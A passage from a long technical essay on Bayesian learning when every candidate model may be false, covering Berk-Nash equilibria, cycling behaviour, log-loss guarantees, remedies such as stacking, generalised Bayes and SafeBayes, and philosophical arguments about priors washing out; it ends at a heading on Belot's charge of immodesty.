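If no candidate is true, the posterior concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, by Berk's theorem. When the learner's actions affect the evidence, which candidate is closest depends on those actions, and the actions depend on the learner's beliefs. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* as an outcome in which the actions are optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs put weight only on the candidates that are closest given those actions.

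For a single learner, Liang gives the definition as follows. A strategy σ assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each signal the learner may see before acting. The distance of a model M from the truth under σ is

K(σ, M) = Σ (share of signal s and action a under σ) × D(true outcomes after s and a ‖ M's outcomes after s and a)

A strategy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief gives probability only to the models with the smallest K(σ, M) and makes σ optimal for the learner. The learner can be wrong about anything that σ never brings about.

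In Liang's example, a researcher's project is good or bad with equal probability. The researcher sees a positive or negative reaction and then chooses high or low effort. A journal accepts the paper only if the project is good and the effort is high. The project is good with probability 2/3 after a positive reaction and 1/3 after a negative one. High effort earns 1 if the paper is accepted and −1 if it is rejected. Low effort would earn 2 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.

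The researcher considers two models, both wrong. Model θ₁ overestimates the value of effort, and model θ₂ gives a paper some chance of acceptance after low effort. The question is whether working hard only after a positive reaction is an equilibrium. Under that strategy, the researcher sees only two situations, each half of the time.

| Situation | True chance of acceptance | Under θ₁ | Under θ₂ |
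|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reaction, high effort | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Negative reaction, low effort | 0 | 0 | 1/10 |

The distances are

K(σ, θ₁) = ½ [(2/3) ln(8/9) + (1/3) ln(4/3)] = 0.0087

K(σ, θ₂) = ½ ln(10/9) = 0.0527

Liang gives these quantities in base-10 logarithms, as 0.0038 and 0.02. The evidence favours θ₁ by an average of 0.044 per project in natural logarithms, so at that rate the researcher is 99% sure of θ₁ after about 104 projects.

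The strategy is also optimal under θ₁. After a positive reaction, high effort has an expected payoff of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, compared with 0 for low effort. After a negative reaction, the chance of acceptance with high effort is 1/2 under θ₁, so both levels of effort have an expected payoff of 0 and low effort is optimal. The strategy is therefore a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

However, the equilibrium depends on a tie. If θ₁ put the last probability at 60%, the researcher would also work hard after negative reactions, and the strategy would not be an equilibrium. The true probability is 1/3, but a researcher who never works hard after a negative reaction never sees the evidence for this. The mistake is harmless here because the strategy is also the best one for someone who knows the truth.

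### Actions that never settle

There may be no equilibrium in which the learner always takes the same action. Jin credits Nyarko (1991) with showing that a misspecified learner's actions may cycle forever, because the model that best fits the data from each action is one under which a different action is better.

For example, a second seller can charge only $8 or $11. In reality, 60% of customers buy at $8 and 40% buy at $11. The "sensitive" candidate model predicts 70% and 40%, while the "insensitive" one predicts 60% at both prices. The sensitive model is therefore correct only at $11, and the insensitive model only at $8.

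| Price charged | Divergence of the truth from "sensitive" | Divergence of the truth from "insensitive" | Model that gains | Best price under that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.0226 | 0 | insensitive | $11 |
| $11 | 0 | 0.0811 | sensitive | $8 |

The seller charges $8 when the probability of "sensitive" is above 60% and $11 when it is below. The evidence lowers this probability at $8 and raises it at $11, so the posterior keeps crossing 60% and the seller keeps changing the price. A learner who observed customers at only one price would become certain of one of the two models, but this seller never becomes permanently certain of either.

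Although the price never settles, the share of customers who see each price does. The log odds keep returning to the same level, so their average change per customer must go to zero in the long run. If f is the share of customers who see $8, then

0.0226 f = 0.0811 (1 − f)

which gives f = 78%. The seller earns $4.71 per customer on average, 9 cents less than from charging $8 every time, and no amount of experience closes the gap.

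*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) develops this idea into a general method. It shows that the posterior eventually concentrates on the models closest to the truth, where the distance under each action is weighted by how often the learner has taken that action. The frequencies of past actions therefore approximately determine the learner's beliefs, and so the next action. This lets the paper use a generalised differential equation to approximate how the frequencies change over time. In the seller example, the "sensitive" model is closer when the seller has charged $8 less than 78% of the time, so the seller charges $8 and that share rises. Above 78%, the "insensitive" model is closer and the share falls.

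Esponda and colleagues find that in some of Nyarko's examples, as here, the learner's action never converges but the frequency of each action does. An equilibrium in which the learner mixes two actions then describes the long-run share of each action, even though the learner never randomises. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which a misspecified learner's action frequencies never converge.

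Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack obtained sharper results for single actions in 2021. As Jin reports, they proved that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is a *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is a best reply whichever of the closest outcome distributions the learner comes to believe in. If an action were best under only one of several equally close distributions, the learner would drop it when the posterior swung to another. They also showed that an action is stable, in a strong sense, exactly when it is strictly best under every belief about the closest models. The researcher's strategy is not stable in this sense because of the tie after a negative reaction. Neither of the seller's prices is a Berk-Nash equilibrium by itself, so neither can be the long-run outcome.

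Jin cites a 2017 result by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack that a patient learner's beliefs may fail to converge even when the beliefs of a learner who cares only about immediate reward do.

### Cycles when the truth is a candidate

If the true model is on a finite list, the learner's beliefs cannot cycle in this way. The odds of each false model against the true one are a martingale or supermartingale whatever actions the learner takes. These odds are never negative, so with probability 1 they converge to a finite limit, and the learner's beliefs converge too. The limiting beliefs may still put some probability on a false model, as they did for the seller who was stuck at $10.

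Jin's *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* shows that learning over a continuum of parameters can differ from learning over finitely many. Many parameters may fit the data equally well under a given action, and the posterior then favours those with the smallest local learning coefficient. Jin calls an action a *singular equilibrium* if it is a best reply to a belief restricted to these parameters, and proves that every long-run action is a singular equilibrium, even if the learner plans ahead.

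There may be no such action. The true parameter always fits the data, but under some action a false parameter may fit equally well and have a smaller coefficient. Belief then moves to the false parameter, under which a different action may be best. Data from that action can move belief away from the false parameter, and the learner may never settle. In Nyarko's cycles, the actions change which outcome distribution fits best. In Jin's, they change which parameter the posterior concentrates on among those that predict the same distribution, so cycles can persist even when the learner's model is correctly specified.

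This is consistent with Easley and Kiefer's convergence result, which allows exceptions for a set of true parameters with prior probability zero. Jin's cycles occur only for true parameters in such a set, because only an exact coincidence lets a false parameter with a smaller coefficient match the truth. A learner with a smooth prior is therefore certain in advance that no such cycle will happen, although someone who knows the true parameter may know that one will.

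## What the posterior's predictions guarantee, and remedies when every candidate is false

The seller who is stuck at $10 never finds out which demand model is true, but correctly predicts that each customer has a 50% chance of buying. Predicting well is easier than identifying the true model. If the true model is on the list, the total loss from not knowing it has an upper limit that depends only on its prior probability. If every candidate is false, the learner can lose something on every prediction. Statisticians and economists have proposed several remedies for this.

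### The total cost of not knowing the true model

To predict the next outcome, the learner averages the candidates' probabilities for it, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A common score for a prediction is its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The learner's *extra* log loss is its log loss minus that of someone who knows the true model. Averaged over the next outcome, the extra log loss is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the learner's prediction.

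Before seeing any evidence, the learner gives a whole sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ w_Q Q(x)

where the sum runs over all candidates Q and w_Q is the prior of Q. None of the terms is negative, so M(x) is at least wT(x), where T is the true model and w is its prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance. M(x) is also the product of the learner's successive predictions, so taking logarithms gives

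total extra log loss = ln[T(x)/M(x)] ≤ ln(1/w)

The limit is 0.69 nats for two equally likely models and 4.6 nats for a true model with a prior of 1%. It holds for every sequence of any length, no matter how similar the candidates are. The outcomes need not be independent, and the list of candidates can be infinite. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves the average form for any countable list, a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1978. A learner who compares a fair coin with the rival whose bias fades like 1/k may never identify the truth, but loses at most 0.69 nats over endless tosses.

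By Bayes' rule, T(x)/M(x) is the true model's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. The extra log loss so far is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the true model's probability has grown. Slow identification delays this loss but does not increase it. The table shows the average extra loss when model A is true and the learner starts at even odds.

| Runs of the device | Average extra log loss, rival B | Average extra log loss, rival C |
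|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The limit on log loss also limits how often the predictions can be far from the truth. Hutter shows that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all outcomes and all predictions, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w). Even over infinitely many runs, the predicted probability of *a* is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 in at most 34 runs on average if the two models started equally likely, and in at most 230 if the true one started at 1%. If a learner acts on the predictions and its losses are bounded, Hutter finds that its extra loss compared with someone who knew the truth grows no faster than the square root of that person's loss, so the extra loss per decision goes to zero.

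An unlucky learner can still be badly wrong for a while. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) considers a fair coin whose only rival is a model that always predicts the same side, say heads. Suppose the two models start at even odds and the coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The learner is then 99.9% sure of the false model and gives the next toss a 1 in 2,050 chance of tails. When tails comes, the learner's log loss is 6.93 nats higher than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. But its loss on the ten heads was 6.24 nats lower, so its total excess loss is again 0.69 nats.

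The danger to this learner shows up in the loss expected before each toss, which adds up to 16.4 nats over the first eleven tosses. Averaged over all sequences, the sum of these expected losses is at most ln(1/w). Lattimore and colleagues prove that it exceeds

e × ln(6/δ) × [ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)]

with a probability of at most δ. With w = ½ and δ = 1%, this is 104 nats. They use the example of the fair coin to show that no much better guarantee is possible.

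### When slow identification is expensive

Models that are hard to tell apart give similar predictions, so confusing them does little harm as long as the learner is predicting the same kind of outcomes it has already seen. Confusing them can do much more harm when the learner uses its choice of model for another purpose.

Suppose that models A and C describe devices from two manufacturers, only one of which used a part that will fail. After 100 typical runs of a device that follows model A, a learner who started at even odds gives A a probability of 66.8%. Predicting the next run then adds 0.0008 nats of extra loss on average, while predicting whether the part will fail adds 0.40 nats, nearly 500 times as much. The limit of 0.69 nats covers the total extra loss from both kinds of prediction, but most of that loss can come from this one question, and the limit does not apply to the money or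 safety that depends on the answer.

The seller who charges $10 has zero extra log loss on every customer, but if demand is flat, the seller earns 33 cents less from each one than at the best price. The predictions are perfect for the price charged, but the seller needs to know what would happen at other prices.

### The limit when the true model is missing

The inequality M(x) ≥ w_Q Q(x) holds for every candidate, true or false. If the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution T that is not on the list, then for every candidate Q

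average total extra log loss after n outcomes ≤ n × D(T‖Q) + ln(1/w_Q)

The learner therefore predicts nearly as well as the closest candidate, whichever one that is. For the device that gives *a* on two runs in three, model A has a divergence of 0.0487, so the learner's expected excess log loss over 1,000 runs is at most 48.7 + 0.69 = 49.4 nats. The second term comes from the prior and does not grow with the number of runs, so it matters only early on, but a strong prior can extend that period. With prior odds of 1000 to 1 against A, model B gives the smaller bound for about the first 870 runs.

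When every candidate is false, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of outcomes, but Hutter describes two cases in which it does not. In one, the list contains a false candidate whose total divergence from the truth is finite. For example, if the list includes the coin whose bias fades like 1/k but not the fair coin itself, the limit rises by only 0.726 nats.

In the other case, chance picks one of the candidates once, before the first run. If a factory sets each device to the probabilities of A or B with equal chance, a learner with equal priors on A and B gives every sequence exactly the right probability. This no longer holds if the device chooses randomly between A and B before each run. The device then gives *a* 65% of the time, independently on each run, and the learner settles on B and loses an average of 0.046 nats per run.

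### Averaging is not combining

The limit for a list of false models is only an upper bound, and a weighted average of those models can predict better than any one of them. For a fair coin with candidates at 1/4 and 3/4, an equal mixture gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. A learner with equal priors starts with this perfect prediction, but one head moves the predicted probability of heads to 5/8. The posterior is nearly certain of one candidate most of the time, so most later predictions diverge from the true probabilities by about 0.144 nats each. Over 10,000 tosses, the total divergence averages about 1,395 nats, close to the upper bound of 1,439, whereas keeping the equal mixture throughout would make it zero.

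Minka explained this behaviour in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), a reply to an experiment in which Bayesian averaging did worse than other ways of combining models. Bayes' rule assumes that a single hypothesis generated all the data. In what Minka called soft model selection, the weights represent uncertainty about which one, and this uncertainty disappears as data accumulate.

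Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a hypothesis about the class boundary. An equal vote among the three is always right, but the posterior concentrates on the circle that makes the fewest errors, so more training data make the predictions worse. This would happen even if the circles' error rates differed as little as 20% and 19.99%.

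### Learning the weights of a combination

*Stacking* combines the candidates' predictions using the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate. For each observation, the analyst works out what every candidate would have predicted from the other observations, then finds the weights, positive and summing to one, that give the combination the lowest total log loss. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, compares stacking with Bayesian model averaging and treats them as the two widely used Bayesian methods for combining predictions.

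In the coin example, the candidates have no parameters to estimate, so the combination weights depend only on the proportion of heads. If 520 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the best weight on the 3/4 candidate is 54%. The combination then gives heads a probability of 0.52, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.0008 nats per toss. The same data give posterior odds of 3⁴⁰ to 1 for the 3/4 candidate, whose divergence is 0.144 nats per toss.

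Stacking converges more slowly than the posterior when one of the candidates is true. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, then after 100 tosses about half of learners who use stacking still give the false candidate some weight, about 7% on average. By then, the typical posterior odds against it are e⁵⁵ to 1. Stacking weights also aren't probabilities that a candidate is true, so they don't help a learner who has to identify the right model.

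Economists have studied a related rule. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, consider learners who move only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior from the old belief

Psychologists proposed the rule in the 1960s to describe how people underreact to evidence. Bervoets and colleagues apply it in Berk's setting, where the finite list of candidates may not include the truth. They let γ shrink as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n, and prove that the learner's predictions converge to those of the combination of candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. For the coin, the belief converges to 50% on each candidate. For the device with a frequency of 2/3, it converges to 5/9 on A and 4/9 on B, which together predict a frequency of exactly 2/3.

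The proof splits each step into its average and a random remainder. The average step always moves the belief towards a combination that predicts better. When γ is small, the random remainders cancel out over many steps. Ordinary Bayesian updating adds up log-likelihood ratios without shrinking them, so in a tie the random part grows without limit.

If γ stays constant, the belief keeps fluctuating, but for small γ it spends most of its time near the best combination. When γ is above 1 (overreaction), the belief can swing wildly. Bervoets and colleagues also suggest using the rule to detect when the true model is missing. If the candidates are all different and the belief does not approach certainty about one of them, none of them is true.

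A learner who predicts better does not always have more accurate beliefs. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two possible states and a signal that is high with probability 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other. If the learner wrongly thinks these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the conservative learner ends with a belief of 7/24 in the true one. If the learner instead thinks they are 9/10 and 1/10, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the conservative learner's belief in it stops at 17/24. The conservative learner ends closer to the truth only when the Bayesian fails to identify the true state.

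The conservative rule finds the true model if it is on the list, but it can be extremely slow. If model A is true, the factor in favour of B averages 1, so the average step is close to zero when the learner is nearly certain of A. By a rough calculation, a learner who starts at even odds between A and B, with γ = 1/n, is still only about 85% sure of A after a million runs. By then, the learner's total log loss exceeds model A's by several thousand nats, compared with at most 0.69 for a Bayesian. The conservative rule is therefore a poor choice for someone with good reason to think the list contains the true model.

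### Raising the likelihood to a power

In *generalised Bayes*, the learner raises every likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' rule, so each outcome adds η times its log-likelihood ratio to the log odds. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with η = 0 the posterior always equals the prior.

A small η can restore a guarantee that ordinary updating loses when every candidate is false. When the device gives *a* on two runs in three, the factor for B over A, raised to the power 0.0368, averages 1. A learner who starts from even odds and updates with η = 0.0368 therefore has at most a 1/99 chance of ever favouring B by 99 to 1, compared with about 83% under ordinary updating. However, learning is slower. The average log odds take about 15,800 runs to reach the 99% level for A, compared with 581 under ordinary updating. If A is true, they take about 650 runs instead of 24.

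Grünwald and van Ommen explain why this works. If η is small enough, the update is the same as ordinary Bayesian learning with a modified list in which the closest candidate is replaced by the true distribution. The usual results for a well-specified list then apply.

Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments show both the failure and the repair. The posterior moved to worse and larger models. All the variables were zero in about half of the observations, and the outcome was noisy in the rest, but every model assumed constant noise. The closest model used four variables, and the largest used 50. The ordinary posterior had large squared errors and underestimated them. It eventually recovered, but took longer when another 50 variables were added to the list.

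For about the first hundred observations, these poor predictions had a lower log loss than the closest model. The combined prediction had a small variance where the data were exactly zero, which no single model on the list could match. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. A mixture of false models can therefore have a low log loss without having a low squared error. Hypercompression also helps detect a wrong model or prior. If the prior and the models are right, the probability that the mixture beats the true model by K nats in total is at most e^(−K). In one run the margin reached about 30 nats, so something on the list or in the prior was almost certainly wrong.

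Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with SafeBayes, a method that avoids rewarding hypercompression. For each η on a grid of 25 values, the learner predicts every observation from the earlier ones. Each prediction is scored by the average log loss of the individual models under the posterior, rather than the log loss of their averaged prediction, so a mixture can't gain by predicting better than the models in it. SafeBayes chooses the η with the lowest total loss. In the experiments, it needed about twice as much data when the models were wrong as when they were correct, as one would expect if half of the data are uninformative. With correct models, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. It also computes a new posterior after every observation for each of the 25 values, which takes a lot of computation for large problems.

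*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the approach to models such as logistic regression and reports large improvements on simulated and real data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews several other ways to choose η and warns that a single value cannot in general give the right uncertainty for every parameter.

On a finite list, generalised Bayes with a fixed power also converges to the same single candidate as ordinary Bayes, as Bervoets and colleagues show. In the coin example, a learner with η = 0.1 needs a surplus of 42 heads or tails, instead of 5, to become 99% sure. After 10,000 tosses, the probability of being 99% sure of a false model is still about 68%, compared with 96% for ordinary updating.

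### Updating on the loss that matters

The candidate closest in KL divergence can be a poor choice for the learner's purpose. Suppose that 95% of a sensor's readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 5% are a faulty value of 20. The learner considers a mean of 0 and a mean of 1, both with standard deviation 1, so each reading x again adds ½ − x to the log odds of mean 0. The faulty readings raise the average to 1, so the log odds move towards mean 1 by half a nat per reading on average, although mean 0 is correct for 95% of the readings. Jewson traces this sensitivity to the log loss, which grows without limit as the probability of the observed outcome approaches zero.

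Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let the learner replace the log loss with any loss function that suits the problem. The new belief is the distribution q over the candidates that minimises

average total loss under q + D(q‖prior)

The first term favours candidates that did well on the data, and the second keeps the belief from moving too far from the prior. The solution is

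posterior ∝ prior × exp(−total loss)

If the loss is the log loss, this is Bayes' rule. The order of the data does not matter, and updating in two stages gives the same result as updating once.

For the sensor, the learner could use the absolute difference between the reading and the candidate's mean. A faulty reading then favours mean 1 by only 1, however far away it is, and the log odds move towards mean 0 by an average of 0.30 per reading. Mean 0 wins because most readings are close to 0, which gives it the lower expected absolute error.

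The method's weak point is that a loss has no natural scale, unlike probabilities, which must sum to one. If the learner expressed the same readings in tenths of a unit, the absolute errors would be ten times as large, and the average log odds would reach the 99% level after two readings instead of 16, even though the data and the ranking of the candidates would be the same. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses that the learner must calibrate the weight of the loss against the prior for the result to be meaningful as a probability. Methods for doing this exist, but Jewson notes that the framework itself does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty.

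### Measuring how badly each candidate fits

Li and Dunson, in *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities*, propose a weight that depends only on how well each candidate itself fits, so it can reveal that all of them fit badly:

weight of Q = exp(−n × D(T‖Q))

A true model has an absolute weight of 1. Since T is unknown, Li and Dunson replace it with a flexible reference model that they fit to the same data. For the device, the observed frequencies can serve as a simple reference. After 67 *a*'s in 100 runs, the absolute weights of A and B are about 1.0% and 0.3%, so neither model is adequate. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives the posterior probabilities, 78% and 22%.

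The method needs a good reference, and choosing one can be as hard as improving the list of candidates. The same error in a model also lowers its weight more as the data accumulate. If the device's true frequency of *a* is 79%, model A is almost right, but its weight after 10,000 runs is less than 5%.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, estimate the divergences and the uncertainty in those estimates. For each observation, the analyst records the negative log of the probability that each candidate gave it. The average of these numbers for a candidate estimates its divergence from the truth plus a constant shared by all candidates. The analyst then treats the numbers as data and fits a normal distribution to them, which gives a range of plausible values for the difference between any two candidates' divergences.

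Suppose that 10,000 tosses of the fair coin produce 100 more heads than tails, a typical surplus. The posterior odds for the 3/4 candidate are then 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. The method of Choi and colleagues estimates the difference between the divergences as 0.011 nats per toss, with a standard error of 0.011. This gives a much more reasonable probability of about 84% that the 3/4 candidate is closer to the fair coin.

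The analyst also sets a tolerance, and the method looks for the simplest model whose divergence is within that tolerance of the smallest. If two equally simple models tie, both their scores approach 1. Choi and colleagues test the method on the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, modelled as a mixture of normal distributions. With about 4,000 galaxies, the ordinary posterior favours between 10 and 25 components, and the number keeps rising with the sample size. The new method selects more than 8 components only if the analyst is willing to give up less than 1% of the achievable improvement in fit.

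The method is slower than the ordinary posterior when the list includes the true model. If model A is true, the method typically needs about 45 runs to become 99% sure that A is closer to the truth than B, compared with 24 for the ordinary posterior. The method also estimates uncertainty from the outcomes seen so far, so it can be overconfident when a rare outcome has not yet appeared. In the earlier three-outcome example, a learner who used this method and had not seen the rare third outcome in the first 68 runs would typically be more than 99% sure that M1 is closer to the truth, even though it is farther away.

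### Widening the list

An orthodox Bayesian would keep Bayes' rule and change the list of candidates. Minka did this for the problem of the circles. His learner assumes that some combination of the hypotheses generated the data, rather than a single one, and puts a prior on the combinations. The posterior then converges to the equal vote.

If the learner in the coin example adds a fair coin to the list with a prior of 10%, the ln(1/w) limit keeps the total extra log loss to at most 2.3 nats, however many tosses follow. A learner who is certain of one of the false candidates loses about that much in 16 tosses. A learner who doesn't know which combination to add can spread the prior evenly over all probabilities of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The extra loss then averages about 3.2 nats after 10,000 tosses, compared with 1,395 for the two-candidate list, and grows by only about 1.15 nats each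 time the number of tosses increases tenfold. Hutter proves logarithmic growth of this kind for smooth families of models.

Hutter also considers a list of every probability distribution that a computer program can calculate. A model's prior is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. So if the true model needs 1,000 bits, the total log loss of the posterior's predictions exceeds the true model's by at most 693 nats. But no computer can do this calculation exactly, so it is an ideal rather than a practical method.

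To improve a practical list of candidates, the learner has to add the right kind of model. The 50 extra variables in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment made the predictions worse because none of the new models allowed the noise to vary. On the process that switches between *a* and *b* 70% of the time, a learner who considers every possible proportion of *a*'s still loses 0.082 nats per step, because all those models treat the outcomes as independent. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the problems that the modified rules address. But flexible models can be hard to interpret and slow to compute, and even a very complex one may be wrong.

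## What convergence shows about the rationality of beliefs

Even with better candidates on the list, the learner must still choose a prior for each one. Critics object that this choice is arbitrary, so two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake. Keynes and Carnap hoped to derive the right probabilities from the logical form of sentences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now think this cannot work.

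The usual answer to worries about the choice of prior is that the choice stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Economists rely on this argument too. Most of their models assume that everyone starts with the same prior, and Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe learning from experience as the typical justification for this assumption.

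### How shared evidence washes out the priors

Two learners who agree on the likelihoods always stay the same distance apart in log odds, but near certainty that distance is a tiny gap in probability. If T is true, Q is the only rival, and the learners' prior odds against T are r₁ and r₂, then in a typical long run

difference between their posteriors ≈ |r₁ − r₂| × exp(−n × D(T‖Q))

The table tracks two learners, one who initially gives model A a probability of 10% and one who gives it 90%. Model A is true, and four out of five outcomes are *a*'s.

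| Outcomes | Sceptic's probability of A | Believer's probability of A | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 80 |
| 10 | 43.3% | 98.4% | 55 |
| 25 | 93.2% | 99.9% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 99.94% | 99.999% | 0.06 |

Once both people are fairly sure of the true model, their disagreement halves about every 3.6 outcomes. If the rival model were C instead of B, halving it would take about 99 outcomes. Philosophers and statisticians say that the evidence *washes out* the priors.

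### Hawthorne's induction by elimination

Hawthorne gives a version of the argument that does without exact priors. The posterior of a false candidate Q can never exceed its posterior odds against the true one:

P(Q | x) ≤ P(Q | x) / P(T | x)

Evidence that drives the ratio to zero therefore refutes Q, whatever probability the other candidates have. The true candidate becomes probable because the evidence refutes each of its rivals. A scientist needs only rough limits on the prior ratio. If she judges Q to be between a tenth and ten times as plausible as T, and then sees evidence that favours T by 1000 to 1, her final odds for Q against T are between 1 to 10,000 and 1 to 100.

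Priors do not appear in Hawthorne's convergence theorem, so scientists may revise them along the way, as long as the revisions do not push the true candidate's prior ever closer to zero. Hawthorne holds that priors summarise arguments about plausibility and are not mere whims. Science can't do without them, because a logician can always invent a rival that agrees with a hypothesis on all the evidence so far.

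The history of continental drift shows how much a prior can matter. The coasts of Africa and South America have matching shapes, matching rocks and related species. Nobody could put exact probabilities on these facts, but experts could agree that they were far more likely if the continents had once been joined. But geologists largely dismissed this evidence until the 1960s because they knew of no mechanism that could move continents through the ocean floor.

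The argument depends on shared likelihoods. Hawthorne relaxes this to "directional agreement", under which every outcome favours the same hypothesis for both learners, and is either weak evidence for both or for neither. Hawthorne concludes that evidence that refutes a rival for one learner must refute it for the other. That seems too strong. Suppose two learners want to know which of two factories built a device. One thinks that factory 1's devices give *a* 80% of the time and factory 2's 50%, and the other thinks that the figures are 50% and 20%. Both count every *a* as evidence for factory 1 and every *b* as evidence for factory 2. If the device gives *a* half the time, the first learner's log odds move towards factory 2 by 0.223 per run on average, and the second learner's move towards factory 1 by the same amount. The two learners become certain of opposite answers. Their log-likelihood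 ratios therefore have to be similar in size as well as have the same sign.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Hawthorne completes a list of candidates by adding a *catch-all* hypothesis that none of them is true. Its prior can be any positive number, but it has no definite likelihood, because the claim that some other model is true does not determine how probable an outcome is.

Suppose two learners start with the same priors, 45% on model A, 45% on model B and 10% on the catch-all, and 67 of the first 100 runs give *a*. One learner thinks that every frequency of *a* is equally probable for an unlisted device, and ends with 68% on the catch-all and 25% on A. The other thinks that an unlisted device would give *a* 95% of the time, and ends with practically nothing on the catch-all and 78% on A.

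Hawthorne's solution is to let the catch-all's share shrink gradually. When someone proposes a specific new model, its prior comes out of that share. Until the share is negligible, the learner can compare the listed candidates in pairs but cannot calculate how probable any of them is overall. Hawthorne therefore recommends continuing to test the leading candidate and look for new rivals.

Adding candidates midway can break the guarantee of convergence. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that Bayesian learners should work with a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses and extend it as new ones appear. Wenmackers and Romeijn formalized this proposal, but *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their method can fail to converge to the true hypothesis.

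A learner may wrongly credit a new model with predicting data that its inventor had already seen. A typical sequence of 25 runs has a probability of about 1 in 270,000 under model A. Suppose someone then proposes a model that gives that exact sequence a probability of 1. Even with a prior a thousand times smaller than A's, the new model would lead by about 270 to 1, and when it failed, another could replace it. If the learner counts only the runs after the proposal, the new model can gain a lead only by predicting those runs better than A does, and each run has at least a 20% chance of refuting it. The paper's own solution is a "forward-looking" method that keeps a form of the guarantee.

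### Three different guarantees

The claim that Bayesian learners converge can mean three things, which differ in whose probabilities back the guarantee and in what converges.

| Result | Who gives it probability 1 | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Doob (1949) | The learner, before seeing any evidence | The learner's beliefs, to the truth |
| Blackwell and Dubins (1962) | Each of two learners | Their predictions of future outcomes, to each other |
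| Finite list | Each candidate, on the assumption that it is true | The posterior, to that candidate |

Doob's theorem is about the learner's confidence in their own future beliefs, so it holds even for someone who is certain of one model from the start.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two learners who agree on which events have probability zero. As Acemoglu and colleagues explain, such learners eventually make the same predictions. On a finite list, it is enough that both give positive priors to the same candidates. But they can still disagree about what causes the outcomes they predict. For example, if two manufacturers make identical devices, learners with different priors on who made a particular device will come to make the same predictions about it, but will never agree on the probability that each manufacturer made it.

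If candidate A is true, its posterior converges to 1 with probability 1 according to A, even if the learner gave A a prior of one in a million. Statisticians call this property *consistency*. The finite-list result therefore does not rely on the learner's opinion about which candidate is true. It still allows exceptions with probability zero. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, points out that a fair coin could land heads a third of the time forever, which would convince any reasonable learner that it was biased.

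The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman complained that convergence theorems describe only how Bayesian agents believe they will behave, not how they will behave. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* takes up their complaint and investigates when updated probabilities actually settle, and when two agents' probabilities settle on the same opinion. The complaint is fair when applied to Doob's theorem, but it has much less force for a finite list that contains the truth. An outsider who knows that A is true can calculate when the learner will typically reach 99% probability for A, even if the outsider thinks the learner's prior is absurd. This calculation does require the outsider to know that the truth is on the list.

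### Belief after the evidence one has

A theorem about unlimited evidence implies nothing about anyone's beliefs today. Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) is the standard discussion of this and other weaknesses of the convergence theorems. The KL rate partly answers this objection because it can be used to estimate how many runs are needed to reach a given level of confidence. If everyone's prior odds between A and B lie between 1000 to 1 and 1 to 1000, they will typically all give A a probability of at least 99% after 60 runs. If the rival is C, this takes about 1,640 runs.

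However, these times hold only for priors within the stated range. After 100 typical runs the evidence favours A over B by 235 million to 1, so someone who started at 235 million to 1 against A is now at even odds. The rate shows how extreme a prior must be to outweigh the evidence, but it does not show that such a prior is irrational.

The rate also doesn't help rule out a rival that has made the same predictions so far. For example, a model might match A for the first 1,000 runs and B from then on. Its divergence from A is zero on each of those 1,000 runs, so they don't change the odds of a learner who started at even odds or of one who started at a million to 1 against the rival. Nearly everyone would side with the second learner, but the reason has to come from the prior, since the two models have fitted the evidence equally well. If A is true, about 24 more runs would settle the question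 for the first learner, but someone could then propose a rival that departs from A at run 2,000.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

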